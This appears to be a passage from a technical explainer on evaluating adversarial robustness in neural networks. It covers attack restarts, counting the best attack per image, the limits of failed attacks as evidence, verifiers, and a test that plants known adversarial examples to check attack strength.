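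The value of repeating an attack also depends on how strong the attack is. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tested neural networks that steer four simulated robots across a grid while an attacker slightly alters what each robot sees. As a check, Ahmed ran PGD from five random starts and reported the minimum success. With alterations limited to 0.20, the robots reached 72.5% of their goals after ordinary training, 79.2% after adversarial training and 82.5% with the full defence. Success was 3 to 8 points lower with five starts than with one, and the ranking stayed the same.

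The description doesn't make clear whether Ahmed took the worst of five attempts in each episode, which would measure a persistent attacker, or the lowest of five overall success rates, which would be the attacker's best run.

A bigger concern is that the ten-step attack may be faulty. With the same limit, a single gradient step cut the ordinarily trained network's success to 2.5%, while five restarts of the ten-step attack left it at 72.5%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats an iterative attack that does worse than a single step as a sign of a fault. Both attacks are designed to change individual moves, not to keep the team from its goals, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the small effect of the restarts is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

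### The best attack for each image

A persistent attacker can also switch methods. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another succeeds on images 41 to 100, robust accuracy is 40% under either attack alone but 0% when both are counted.

Duwe and colleagues used the same idea to measure what DACES adds to older label-only attacks. Their "virtual best attack" takes the smallest perturbation that any of five attacks found for each image. Across seven ImageNet networks, its average L2 distance was 1.44 with DACES and 2.26 without it. About two-thirds of this difference comes from the adversarially trained ResNet-101, where leaving out DACES raised the distance from 1.92 to 5.81.

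This measure shows whether a new attack finds something that the others miss, even if it is worse on average. But the group with DACES gets more queries, 150,000 per image instead of 120,000. Any extra attempt can lower a minimum, including a second run of an old attack with a new seed. To separate the effect of DACES from that of an extra attempt, Duwe and colleagues could have replaced DACES with a second run of each older attack in turn.

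They also write that DACES alone beats the other four attacks combined on ResNet-50, with a distance of 1.67 against 1.75. Their table gives 1.92 for the best single attack on that network, so the claim is doubtful.

Robust accuracy is an average over the test set, even when it is based on the best attack found for each image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at a limit of 4/255 does not show how small a perturbation is enough for the images that are easiest to attack. Some of the 10% that were attacked successfully might need a change of only 1/255. A worst-case test should therefore also report the smallest successful perturbations.

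### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack fails on an image with all ten seeds, its chance of success on that image could still be as high as 26% per seed, because an attack with that chance fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After a hundred failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3%. Ruling out smaller chances takes many more seeds.

An adversarial example may exist even if the probability of success is exactly zero. In the earlier example with two entries, (−ε, −ε) fools the classifier, but an attack that starts at (+ε, +ε) and reverses one sign at a time never reaches it, whatever the seed. Real search spaces are far too large to check completely. If every entry of a CIFAR-10 image can change by +ε or −ε, there are about 10⁹²⁵ combinations, and a hundred runs of 10,000 queries test at most a million of them.

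Using a different attack can lower robust accuracy much more than adding seeds. The digit classifier kept 59.8% robust accuracy after a hundred PGD starts, but only 16.7% after one run of Square Attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) links six kinds of failure in gradient-based attacks to faults in the optimisation. Rerunning an attack with a new seed doesn't necessarily fix these faults.

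Only a proof can rule out every perturbation within the limit. The verifier that Le and Cao used attempts such a proof, but it may run out of time, and a proof for one image doesn't apply to other images. Verifiers can also be wrong. Le and Cao cite a benchmark, designed around rounding errors, on which 3% of the verdicts were incorrect.

Without a proof, a tester can at least check whether the attack finds an adversarial example that is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant one as follows:

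1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation limit around an image, and at least one point exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from those at the limit. Skip the image if the separation isn't perfect.
3. Run the original attack on the changed network. The points at the limit are now adversarial examples, so a failure means that the attack is too weak.
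4. Try random points as well, with about as many queries. If they succeed often, the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that such attacks also break the other two. The test works with any type of attack, so researchers could also use it to measure how often an evolutionary attack misses a planted example under different seeds. An attack that passes may still miss some natural adversarial examples, since those may be harder to reach than the planted one.
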